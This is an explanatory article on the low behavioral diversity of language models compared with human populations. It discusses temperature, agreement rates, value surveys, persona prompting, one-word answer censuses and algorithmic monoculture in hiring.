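# Low behavioral diversity of language models compared with human populations

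## What it means for models to vary less than people

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, having learned from a vast body of writing which piece tends to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and so do many agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, for example by screening job applications or placing orders. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have given models and groups of people the same survey questions, economic games and requests for a story or a single word. The models' answers usually spread over fewer options than the people's, even when the models come from competing companies.

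Behavioral diversity is how widely a population's answers or actions vary when every member faces the same question or situation. Low diversity doesn't imply low quality, since a model may give a sensible answer every time, and that may well be the answer people give most often. But the model leaves out the rest of the range of human responses. How much it leaves out depends a good deal on what counts as a member of the population, and studies differ on this more than one would guess from their headlines.

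### How a model arrives at an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds the token to the text and repeats the step. This procedure, called sampling, is why one model can give two different replies to the same question.

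Temperature is a setting that controls how random each draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, as the programming-tutorial site Real Python explains, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. How much variety a higher temperature can add depends on the original probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one word a probability of 99% and the only alternative 1%. At temperature 2, the odds fall from 99:1 to about 10:1 (the square root of 99), so the model still picks the favored word about 91% of the time.

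At temperature 0 the software should always take the highest-scoring token, but identical inputs can still produce different outputs, according to the *Glossary* published by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Users can no longer change the temperature on some current models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the sampling settings as removed in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) requested temperature 0 from 105 models through OpenRouter, and 47 of the routes did not apply the setting. Results reported as "at temperature 0" may therefore have been obtained at a different temperature.

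The probabilities come from training, which has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. This makes it good at continuing a document but not especially good at answering a question. Post-training uses example answers and ratings to turn it into an assistant. In the best-known rating method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank two or more candidate texts, and the training makes outputs like the higher-ranked ones more probable. The finished model's default answer is the one it gives most often when its instructions don't determine the answer.

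### Fifty runs of one model are not fifty people

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models on open-ended requests, separately measures two things that can make a set of model answers look uniform. Within-model agreement is how often two independent runs of the same model give the same answer, and between-model agreement is how often two different models do.

A common study design asks one model the same question many times and compares the spread of its answers with the spread across an equal number of people. The model's answers nearly always vary less. In *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares human and machine judgments, repeated runs at temperature 1.0 recovered 72% of human variability for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. The differences between the models are real and large, but the comparison with people is uneven because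 one person who answers the same question repeatedly is also consistent.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes, and asked them the same questions again two weeks later. People repeated 79.5% of their answers. Two different people agree much less often. In the same data, always choosing the most common answer to each question would match only 59.3% of responses. Two people drawn at random cannot agree more often than that on average, because no other way of answering matches more responses.

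The pattern also appears where no answer is more correct than another. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) drew on an experiment in which people chose which of 88 colors they most associated with a word such as "chalk", and later chose again. A person's two choices tended to be closer together than the choices of two different people. Murthy and colleagues then tried to simulate a population with each of ten models, all small by later standards, by raising the temperature or by persona prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person with a stated age, occupation or other traits. None of the models reached human diversity.

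In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) seem right to treat variation across runs of one model as noise around a single fixed judgment, and variation across people as real differences in how they interpret the question. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate how able a person was based on one sentence, and its ratings hardly changed as the temperature rose from 0 to 2.

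Other models respond more to temperature. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) measured the variety of word associations at temperature 2 and found scores of 33.8 for a Mistral model and 27.5 for a Llama model, not far below the human score of 38.4. A Qwen model scored 2.6, which led the researchers to liken it to a single typical person. A high temperature can therefore bring some models close to the amount of variety found in a human population, but this does not show that their responses differ in the same ways people's do.

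Rerunning a model on the same persona restores little of the individual variation that the persona leaves out. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from the recorded traits of real participants in a European survey. Repeated runs on the same persona added only 12% as much variation as remained among real people after accounting for the same traits.

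The fair comparison is therefore between different models and different people, with one answer, or one distribution of answers, from each. In the no-reward condition of an experiment in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), two runs of one model agreed 58% of the time, two different models 36% and two people 14%. Comparing different models, rather than runs of one model, halves the gap with people from 44 percentage points to 22.

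Even this test has weaknesses. A panel of models contains related ones, such as successive versions from one company, so it has fewer independent members than the number of models listed. The human sample may also be narrow, which would understate how much people vary. Agreement within a single model still matters, because if thousands of agents run on the same model, it measures how similarly they behave, even though it would be unfair to judge models in general by it.

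### Agreement rates and effective numbers

The agreement rate is the probability that two members drawn at random from a population, or one from each of two populations, give the same answer. If a share p₁ of a population gives the first answer, p₂ the second and so on, two random draws both land on the first answer with probability p₁ × p₁. Adding up over all the answers gives

agreement rate within one population = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

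For two populations with shares p and q, the squares become products:

agreement rate between two populations = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

The effective number of answers puts the same information in the form of a count, the number of equally common answers that would give the observed spread. Ecologists use the idea for species, and *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* sets out the two usual versions. One is 1 divided by the sum of squares. The other is the exponential of the entropy, e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) and p₁, p₂, … are the answers' shares. The sum of squares strongly discounts rare answers, while the entropy version weighs each answer in proportion to how common it is, so it comes out a little higher whenever the shares are unequal.

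An invented case shows how the numbers behave. A small charity receives an unexpected gift of money and asks for advice: save it, repair the roof, hire a helper, or advertise? All four are defensible. A large group of people and repeated runs of four models give these answers:

| | Save | Repair | Hire | Advertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
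| Model B | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Model C | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Model D | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The effective number of answers among people is 1/0.30, or 3.3, using the sum of squares, and 3.6 using the entropy. Two runs of model A agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so its effective number of answers is 1/0.82, or 1.2, using the sum of squares. Within-model agreement averages 79% across the four models.

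Agreement between different models varies widely. A and B agree 81% of the time because they share a default answer, while A and D agree only 18% of the time because D, though as consistent as A, has a different default. The average over the six pairs of different models is 47%, which is the figure to compare with the 30% for people. Pooling all the runs would give 55%, but that figure combines agreement within models and agreement between them, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

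Counting one vote per model is simpler. Three models choose saving and one chooses repairs, so three of the six pairs match and the agreement rate is 50%. The sum of squares would give 62.5%, because it also pairs each model with itself. This hardly matters in a large population, but it does in a panel of four, and the formula Ballestero and colleagues apply to their data excludes self-pairs. With one vote per model on 14 everyday categories, Parikh found 2.2 effective answers among models and 8.9 among people.

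In the example, Model A agrees with a randomly drawn person 39% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3), more often than two people agree with each other, because it almost always gives the popular answer. Similarly, in Suchecki and Florès's study, the answers of simulated respondents had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55, for the two models tested, with the estimated typical answer for a given set of traits, compared with 0.44 for real people with those traits. A model can match human averages closely while varying less than people do, so a close match is poor evidence of human variety.

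### The same answer and the same shift

The discussion so far covers one situation at a time. Models can also be alike in how their answers change from one situation to another, and the agreement rate can completely fail to show this.

Suppose two models advise savers on how much of their money to hold in cash. The first recommends 10% in a calm market, 20% in an uneasy one and 40% in a panic. The second recommends 40%, 50% and 70%. They never give the same answer in the same situation, so their agreement rate is zero. But the second always recommends 30 percentage points more than the first, so the correlation between them across the three situations is 1. Two other models both recommend 30% in every situation. Their agreement rate is 100%, but their correlation is undefined because their recommendations never vary. In a panic, clients following the first pair would sell together, while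 clients following the second pair would not sell.

The example matters for synchronization, in which many AI systems take the same action at about the same time because they respond alike to a common event. Synchronization depends on how the systems respond to that event, so matching default answers beforehand are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

In Brousse and Radpour's sentence-rating experiment, people rated the person's ability at 2.07 out of 5 on average when the sentence contained "even" and at 4.31 when it contained "only". The model's averages were 1.41 and 5.00. Both gave higher ratings with "only", but the difference was larger for the model, at 3.59 points compared with 2.24 for people.

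When answers are ratings and exact matches are uninformative, researchers can measure how much models' ratings rise and fall together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human's rating of each case from the model's and then correlated the differences across models. Without the subtraction, two models that both recognize strong candidates would correlate even if they had no quirks in common. Correlations across situations need a human comparison for much the same reason. Bad news moves people in the same direction too, and whether it moves models more uniformly than people is an open question.

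### Shared errors and shared decisions

Agreement between models means something different depending on whether a question has a correct answer. When it does, models can share an error, meaning that several give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

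A shared decision is the same choice made by several models where more than one choice is defensible, as when the charity's advisers say "save". As models improve and learn more of the correct answers, they should make fewer errors, including shared ones. The same reasoning doesn't apply to shared decisions, because choosing one of several reasonable options is not an error.

When models all make the same choice, the results can be worse even if the choice is reasonable. Ballestero and colleagues model a hiring market in which half of the applicants are highly productive and two firms together have posts for half of the applicants. Each firm's AI agent can concentrate on CVs or on cover letters, which are equally informative. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive. If both read the same source, the share falls to 69%, even though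 each agent is as accurate as before. Firms that use the same source rank the applicants identically, so they must go halfway down that ranking to fill their posts. With different sources, each firm can be more selective because it finds good applicants whom the other has missed.

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that behave alike. It can cause the same people to be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' preferences had been random and unrelated, the chance of 20 rejections would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Part of that difference is surely legitimate, since some applicants were a poor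 fit for the job, but a more varied set of employers might have interviewed the others.

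## Survey answers and expressed values

### The "correct answer" effect

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (2024), Park, Schoenegger and Zhu gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 psychology studies, running each study about 1,000 times at temperature 1. The studies came from Many Labs 2, which had already put the same questions to thousands of people. For six of the 14, the researchers could not carry out the planned analysis because almost every run gave the same answer to a question the analysis depended on. They called this the "correct answer" effect, since GPT-3.5 answered about as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2, although none of the questions had a correct answer.

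People split almost evenly when choosing between a kiss from a favorite movie star and $50, while all 520 language model runs selected the kiss. All 1,030 runs on another question gave the answer that pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others is impermissible, while 17% of people thought it permissible.

GPT-3.5's stated political views depended on the order of the answer options. When the options ran from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, 99.6% of runs chose "strongly conservative". When the researchers reversed the list, 99.3% chose "strongly liberal", which was again the last option. Anyone who saw only the first thousand runs would have concluded that the model was firmly conservative, so near-perfect agreement between runs is not evidence of a stable opinion.

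In the same runs, the model also rated how much harm, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity matter to right and wrong. The average ratings of the "liberal" and "conservative" runs differed by less than 0.2 points on all five, while human liberals and conservatives differ by 0.45 to 1.44 points. The ratings hardly changed even though the label flipped completely, as one would expect if the label came from the order of the list.

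The researchers retested nine uniform answers after reordering, and six still appeared in at least 90% of runs. The kiss and the trolley judgment were among the six. These answers can more reasonably be called stable, though only in the sense that one irrelevant change didn't alter them.

### What people choose and what models write

Few users ask a chatbot about its political views. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead studied replies to 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity hacks, a funny wedding toast or help with talking to one's mother. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose a favorite from four possible replies to each.

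A Llama model wrote all the replies. For each prompt the researchers asked it for contrasting answers and picked three by hand, one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the model's ordinary reply. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

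- Traditional values stress religion, family ties and deference to authority. Secular-rational values stress reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change.
- Survival values stress economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values stress tolerance, the environment and a say in decisions.

For example, a traditional reply to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of faith, while a secular one might point out that healing takes time.

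On one dimension, a person scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one. On the other, they scored 1 for a self-expression reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a survival one. A person's position on each dimension was their average score. The main analysis left out cases where people preferred the ordinary reply. 21 models also wrote their own replies to the same prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each of these with the balanced reply and judged which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. On the hand-picked replies, its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time.

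In all five countries, people clustered loosely around the middle, with a substantial share in every corner. In English, nearly all the model scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, and they matched only 41% of human preference scores. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions, not an agreement rate. It overstates the match in one respect, because it includes people who are far more secular than any model.

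The comparison is unfavorable to models in other respects. People chose among replies, whereas models had to write them, and someone who picks a reply about faith might still write something secular to a stranger. A person who picks the balanced reply scores 0.5, but a model scores 0.5 only if the judge finds an exact tie, so a model's reply that leans slightly secular counts as fully secular. Each person's two scores also rest on about 14 choices in total, or fewer if the person liked the ordinary reply, while models' scores average over all the relevant prompts. Chance alone therefore spreads people's scores out more than models' scores.

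Judge bias is unlikely to explain all of the shared lean, though it could produce one by itself. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values, even though the judge was about as accurate as in English. Asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about accessibility, inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but about removing economic barriers, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. French, Italian and Portuguese replies stayed mostly in the same corner as the English ones, with more scatter. The default answer thus depends on the language of the request as well as on the model.

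Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values. At temperature 1, on average across models, only 15% of sets of four replies from one model included a traditional reply, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Replies can be worded entirely differently and still express the same values. The models can write the missing replies, since asking for four that represent diverse values raised the shares to 60% and 53%.

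### Forced choices between values

People and models can be compared more directly when they choose from the same options. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice dilemmas. Each dilemma offered four actions, each representing a different one of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, achievement and benevolence. A respondent's profile was the share of their choices that went to each value. The profiles of ten models, five American and five Chinese, all correlated with one another at 0.99 or higher. Among 47 American participants, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

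That contrast is probably overstated. Each person answered about 110 questions, and most of the models answered all 15,000, in five different wordings. If someone picks a value 10% of the time, the standard error on that share is about 3 percentage points with 107 answers and about a quarter of a point with 15,000. People also gave the same answer only 69% of the time when a question was repeated in the same session, so some of the variety among the 47 is noise. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all the people, which removes most of the noise along with the real differences, the resulting profile correlated at 0.99 with the models' average.

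Two models with matching value profiles can still make different decisions, since they could choose security equally often but in different dilemmas. How similar models appear also depends on the test format. On a standard values questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with the other models averaged only 0.70, while all other pairs correlated above 0.85.

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) used just five values and controlled more carefully for the order of the options. Each of its ten scenarios set two values against each other. In one, a user with little savings and no new job wants help writing a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The assistant can first go over the user's finances and alternatives, which the researchers count as helpfulness, or write the letter as requested, which they count as autonomy. The 1,649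 American adults and 23 models saw every scenario with the options in both orders, and a choice counted toward the profile only if it stayed the same when the order was reversed. GPT-3.5's political answers would have failed this test. The models also saw 20 paraphrases of each scenario.

| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 of 23 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 of 23 |
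| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 of 23 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 of 23 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 of 23 |

By these counts, two people drawn at random share a top value 23% of the time, and two different models do so 31% of the time. The models are only somewhat more alike than the people on this measure. The more notable difference is that two of the five values are no model's top value.

The researchers' headline figure, that the models cover about 2% of the human range, is far more dramatic, but both numbers can be right. A profile of five shares that add up to 100% is a point in a four-dimensional space, and the 2% is the volume enclosed by the models' points divided by the volume enclosed by the people's. Along each axis the models cover about 39% of the human spread, and 0.39 to the fourth power is 0.023. Part of the gap probably also comes from sample size, since 1,649 people will include more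 extreme cases than 23 models.

In the same data, about 60% of participants gave autonomy more weight than any model did. Participants agreed most in a scenario about satire, where 74% favored autonomy and most of the models chose against it.

The gap seems to be growing, but not at every company. In low-stakes scenarios, the oldest GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models in the study chose autonomy in 14% to 67% of their consistent answers, and the newest in 0% to 3%. The newest Claude and Grok models still chose it in 28% and 33%. Each percentage is based on about 30 to 40 answers, so the directions of the changes are more reliable than their sizes.

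*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, also supports a weaker conclusion than its summary suggests. It scored 106 models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values. On its two-dimensional map, the models are close together at the edge of the human population, with smaller open models (those anyone can download) more scattered. But the mapping technique keeps near neighbors together without preserving distances, so distances on the map don't reliably measure how much values differ.

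Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from the human average, while Doubao 1.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, is 0.536 from it, so the two models must be at least 0.97 apart. The average distance between people in the study is 0.527. At least some models from different companies therefore differ more in their values than two typical people do, even if most models depart from the human average in a similar direction.

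Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the respondents of any nation. This comparison is again uneven, because it sets repeated runs of one model against answers from many people. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were large exceptions, with spreads of 0.480 and 0.453, against an average of 0.159 for the closed models.

### Whether personas restore the human spread

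None of these experiments assigned the models personas. Persona prompting is an obvious remedy for uniform answers, and many researchers already use it to simulate survey respondents. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu tried a simple version on the trolley question, prompting GPT-3.5 to answer as a person with a random combination of traits, for example a Black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. In all 982 runs, the answer was still that the push was impermissible.

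Personas had more effect in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), by Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues. An earlier study had asked 598 European Americans and Latin Americans how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations, on a scale from 1 to 6. The new study put the same questions to six models, 190 times each, with a European American, Mexican or Chilean persona. The models' ratings resembled one another (an average correlation of 0.72) more than they resembled people's (0.47). Neither correlation compares people with other people, so neither measures how much people vary.

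Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated the effective number of answers using the entropy version. They found that people in the United States used the equivalent of 4.9 of the six points on the scale, while the models used 2.8 on average. The human figure was 5.3 for both Mexico and Chile, and the models' figures were about 3.3 for Mexico and 3.2 for Chile.

Phi 4 and Qwen 3 were exceptions when they rated friendly feelings as a Mexican or a Chilean, giving answers that varied at least as much as people's. But Qwen 3 gave the least varied answers of the six models with the European American persona, so a model's low diversity with one persona is weak evidence of low diversity with another.

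Raising the temperature made Qwen's answers significantly more varied but worsened their match with the human cultural differences. For every persona, all six models rated emotions that build closeness, such as friendly feelings, above those that assert the self, such as pride, whereas European Americans in the human study did the reverse. Asking the models to choose directly between two emotions corrected this mismatch only for Gemini.

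On opinion surveys, the evidence for persona prompting is mixed at best. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers by Americans to the World Values Survey. Adding personal traits to the prompt gave no clear overall improvement and often made the models match human answers less well. Results for most questions hardly changed, and most of the decline was in a few questions and some underrepresented groups. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more promising results for certain types of question and for groups whose views are close to the majority's. The results for these groups are of limited use for simulating disagreement, because models without a persona already tend to give the majority view.

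A more detailed persona may not make a model's answers as varied as people's. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined four sets of simulated respondents, some with personas built from hundreds of a real person's earlier answers. In three sets, the answers clearly varied too little, with a typical standard deviation between 50% and 65% of the human one. In the fourth, an older set of political questions answered by GPT-3, the spread was closer to that of people.

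Ahn and colleagues mainly asked whether a simulated respondent captures what is distinctive about the person it represents. Suppose the average answer to a question is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and one person answers 80 (+20 from the average) and another 45 (−15). A model that predicts 60 for both is fairly close each time but captures none of the difference between them. The researchers therefore subtracted the average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions, correlated the remainders across all people and questions, and squared the correlation to get the share of individual variation that the predictions explain.

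An early version of the paper reported this share as 3.05%, against a human retest benchmark of 53.6%. The revised version reports 4.44% for the same main dataset, using the best available prompt, against a benchmark of 61.2%. Across the four datasets, the models explain between 1.8% and 10.8%.

The benchmark comes from people who answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. The correlation between their deviations on the two occasions, 0.612, estimates the share of the variation that is stable enough for any method to predict. Even people's own first answers would not reach this ceiling as predictions of their second, because first answers contain noise too. Scored the same way as the models, they would explain about 37% of the variation (0.612 squared). GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3% on the same survey, which is still far behind when compared with the fairer figure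 of 37%.

The personas carry some information. In the early version's analysis, the researchers reassigned them to other participants 10,000 times, and the explained share never exceeded 0.028%. But in all four datasets, a predictor that always gave other people's average answer was more accurate than the language model.

This is likely because the stable part of a person's answers is mostly specific to particular questions. In the survey with repeated answers, a general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6% of the individual variation, while stable reactions to specific questions accounted for 55%. A list of traits and past answers helps only with questions related to what is on the list. Consistent with this, the model did better on policy questions than on the rest.

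Training a model further on people's survey answers can widen the spread of its predictions without helping it predict how individuals differ. Ahn and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with a version that other researchers had trained on the participants' earlier answers. On new questions, the spread of the trained version's predictions was closer to that of the real answers, but the predictions explained only 2.3% of the individual variation, about half as much as GPT-4.1's did.

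## Single-word answers, metaphors and stories

One-word answers need almost no scoring because two of them either match or don't, whereas decisions about how to score ratings and value profiles affected several of the survey results. Parikh's one-word census has 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh tested 105 models from more than twenty developers, putting each prompt to each model eight times, in separate conversations and at a requested temperature of 1. Three of the models answered only 31 of the prompts. Parikh's program counted exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation and treating plurals and spelling variants as the same word.

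Measures used on longer text can count differences in style as differences in content. In a trial run with free-form answers, one such measure ranked the content of Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, as the most different from the rest, but the difference was in its wordiness and formatting. When Ernie had to reply with one word, its answers were more conventional than the typical model's.

### Oak, hammer and serendipity

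Across all models and runs, 95% of the answers to "Name a tree" were "oak". "Hammer" made up 95% of the answers for tools, "rose" 92% for flowers and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. Answers varied more in categories without an obvious typical member, such as virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up 23%.

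The prompt "Pick a word" allows any word in the language, but 372 of 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity". The next most common answer, "apple", appeared 44 times.

The one-word instruction doesn't seem to cause the agreement. When Parikh dropped it and took the first answer in each longer reply, "oak" still had 95%, although "rose" fell from 93% to 85%. Names were an exception. With one word allowed, the most common painter was Picasso, at 59%, while longer replies most often named Vincent van Gogh first, whose name is more than one word.

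Models do not simply pick the most frequent word. The top answer was the category's most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. The top answers averaged 63% of the total, but would have averaged 12% if models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency. Parikh's tests of partly trained models suggest that post-training on example answers produces the largest shift toward the common answers.

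The 87 models from the large American and Chinese developers and from companies that serve businesses were slightly more uniform than the full panel, so small or obscure models don't explain the uniformity either. These 87 gave "serendipity" 49% of the time, compared with 28% for the other 18, which include small open models and ones that hobbyists have tuned for role-play.

### Scoring one model against the others

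To measure how conventional a single model is, Parikh computes the surprisal of each of its answers:

surprisal = −log₂ [(c + 1) / (N + V)]

Here c is the number of times the other models gave the same answer, N is the total number of answers from the other models, and V is the number of distinct answers in the category. Adding 1 to c keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

"Pick a word" drew 816 answers containing 122 distinct words. If one model replied "serendipity" all eight times, the other models gave that word 364 times in 808 answers, so its surprisal is −log₂(365/930), or about 1.3 bits. If the model instead gave eight of the 24 "lantern" answers, the others gave "lantern" 16 times, and the surprisal is −log₂(17/930), or about 5.8 bits. A word that no other model gave would have a surprisal of about 9.9 bits. Each additional bit means that an answer is half as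 common among the other models.

A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00 bits, which is what a model would get if each of its answers made up half of the other models' answers. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30 bits, which is equivalent to each answer making up about 2.5%. Almost a third of Phi-4's answers came from no other model, while 27 models gave no unique answers.

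Some models score high because they have unusual defaults. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. Others have ordinary defaults but vary a lot from run to run. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04, the fifth-highest, at temperature 1. When Parikh requested temperature 0, its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of any model. A population of WizardLM-2 agents would look diverse or extremely uniform depending on the temperature. Fable 5 adds variety to a mixed population, but its copies differ little from one another.

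Reasoning before answering seems to push models toward the common answer. For 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, the average score was 2.10 without reasoning and 1.54 with the default setting. The opposite result would have been plausible, since a model could use reasoning to identify and avoid obvious choices such as "oak".

### The second choice is shared too

Models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. Parikh found that "mustard" made up 91% of condiment answers other than "ketchup", "Tesla" 95% of inventor answers other than "Edison", and "mango" 77% of fruit answers other than "apple". Removing the most common answer could therefore leave a set of AI systems almost as uniform as before.

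Asking for something unusual has a similar result. In an earlier version of the census with 44 models, asking for an unusual fruit produced 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain request, but "durian" and "rambutan" made up 78% of the answers.

Parikh also tested 5,460 pairs of models and found none that were especially alike, after allowing for how often each model avoids the top answer and how far down the list it then goes. With 96 categories, though, such a test can easily miss a real link between two models. When Parikh pooled models by family, models in the same family shared specific rare answers. A model's closest match came from its own family in 56 of 93 cases, compared with 43 expected from those two tendencies alone. Family membership therefore adds to the agreement already found across companies.

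### How people answer the same prompts

Parikh compared the models' answers with data from about 2004, in which American undergraduates listed as many members of a category as they could. The comparison uses only the first item on each student's list. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that the two datasets share. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students listed "oak" first.

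Models almost never give the other answers that are popular among people. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of students, but it appeared 3 times in 828 model answers. "Tomato" was the first vegetable named by 11% of students and in 0.2% of model runs, though the models' low rate may be because a tomato is botanically a fruit.

Those percentages pool repeated runs of each model. The count with one vote per model gave 2.2 effective answers for models and 8.9 for people. In that count, the top answer had 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's, and the two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of 14 categories. The models concentrated on a few answers, but 92% of their votes went to answers that at least one student also gave.

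The clearest exception is "Name a country". Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived. Only two of the models' 820 answers were the United States, and the rest were spread among Japan, France, Canada and others. Living in the same place can lead people to the same answer, and a sample of people from many countries would presumably have given more varied answers.

The students and the models followed different procedures, so this isn't a matched experiment. A student starting a list may choose the first word less carefully than someone who can give only one. Wording also matters. Models said "diamond" 30% of the time when asked for "a gemstone", but 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone", the wording in the student data. (Parikh reran the six categories where the wording differed, on 44 models.) The shared categories also tend to have an obvious typical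 member. The narrow student sample, by contrast, probably makes the gap look smaller, because a broader group of people would likely have varied more. A gap of 2.2 to 8.9 seems too large for these differences to remove, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Longer replies and the problem of measuring them

Most requests to chatbots call for more than one word. *Artificial Hivemind* used 100 open-ended requests from a collection of about 26,000 that its researchers had drawn from real chatbot conversations. One was for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, another for a description of a line of iPhone cases. In the main analysis, 25 models each wrote 50 replies to every request at temperature 1.

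Replies of this length seldom match exactly, so the researchers compared embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate program computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how similar two directions are, and it is 1 when they are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

In 79% of cases, the 50 replies that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Replies to different requests, which the researchers used as a baseline, scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote the same complete motto, which is less surprising because they come from the same company.

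The same study collected ratings from 25 people for each of a large set of replies. The raters often disagreed about which of two replies was better, so it's hard to justify the models' narrow range by saying that people agree on the best reply. Automated scorers like those developers use in post-training matched the raters' average scores less closely when the raters disagreed or the replies were similar in quality.

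The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, 1,250 replies appeared to form two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other comparisons appeared less often. The figures total more than 100% because some replies offered several metaphors. The original researchers supplied another 2,150 replies, from 43 other models. A river appeared in 90.2% of these and weaving in just 3.3%.

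So the replies have one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rarer ones. They are still very similar. Among the 617 replies that committed to a single metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. The long tail matters more for remedies, because the rarer metaphors already appear without any special request, and rewording the prompt raised the measured variety.

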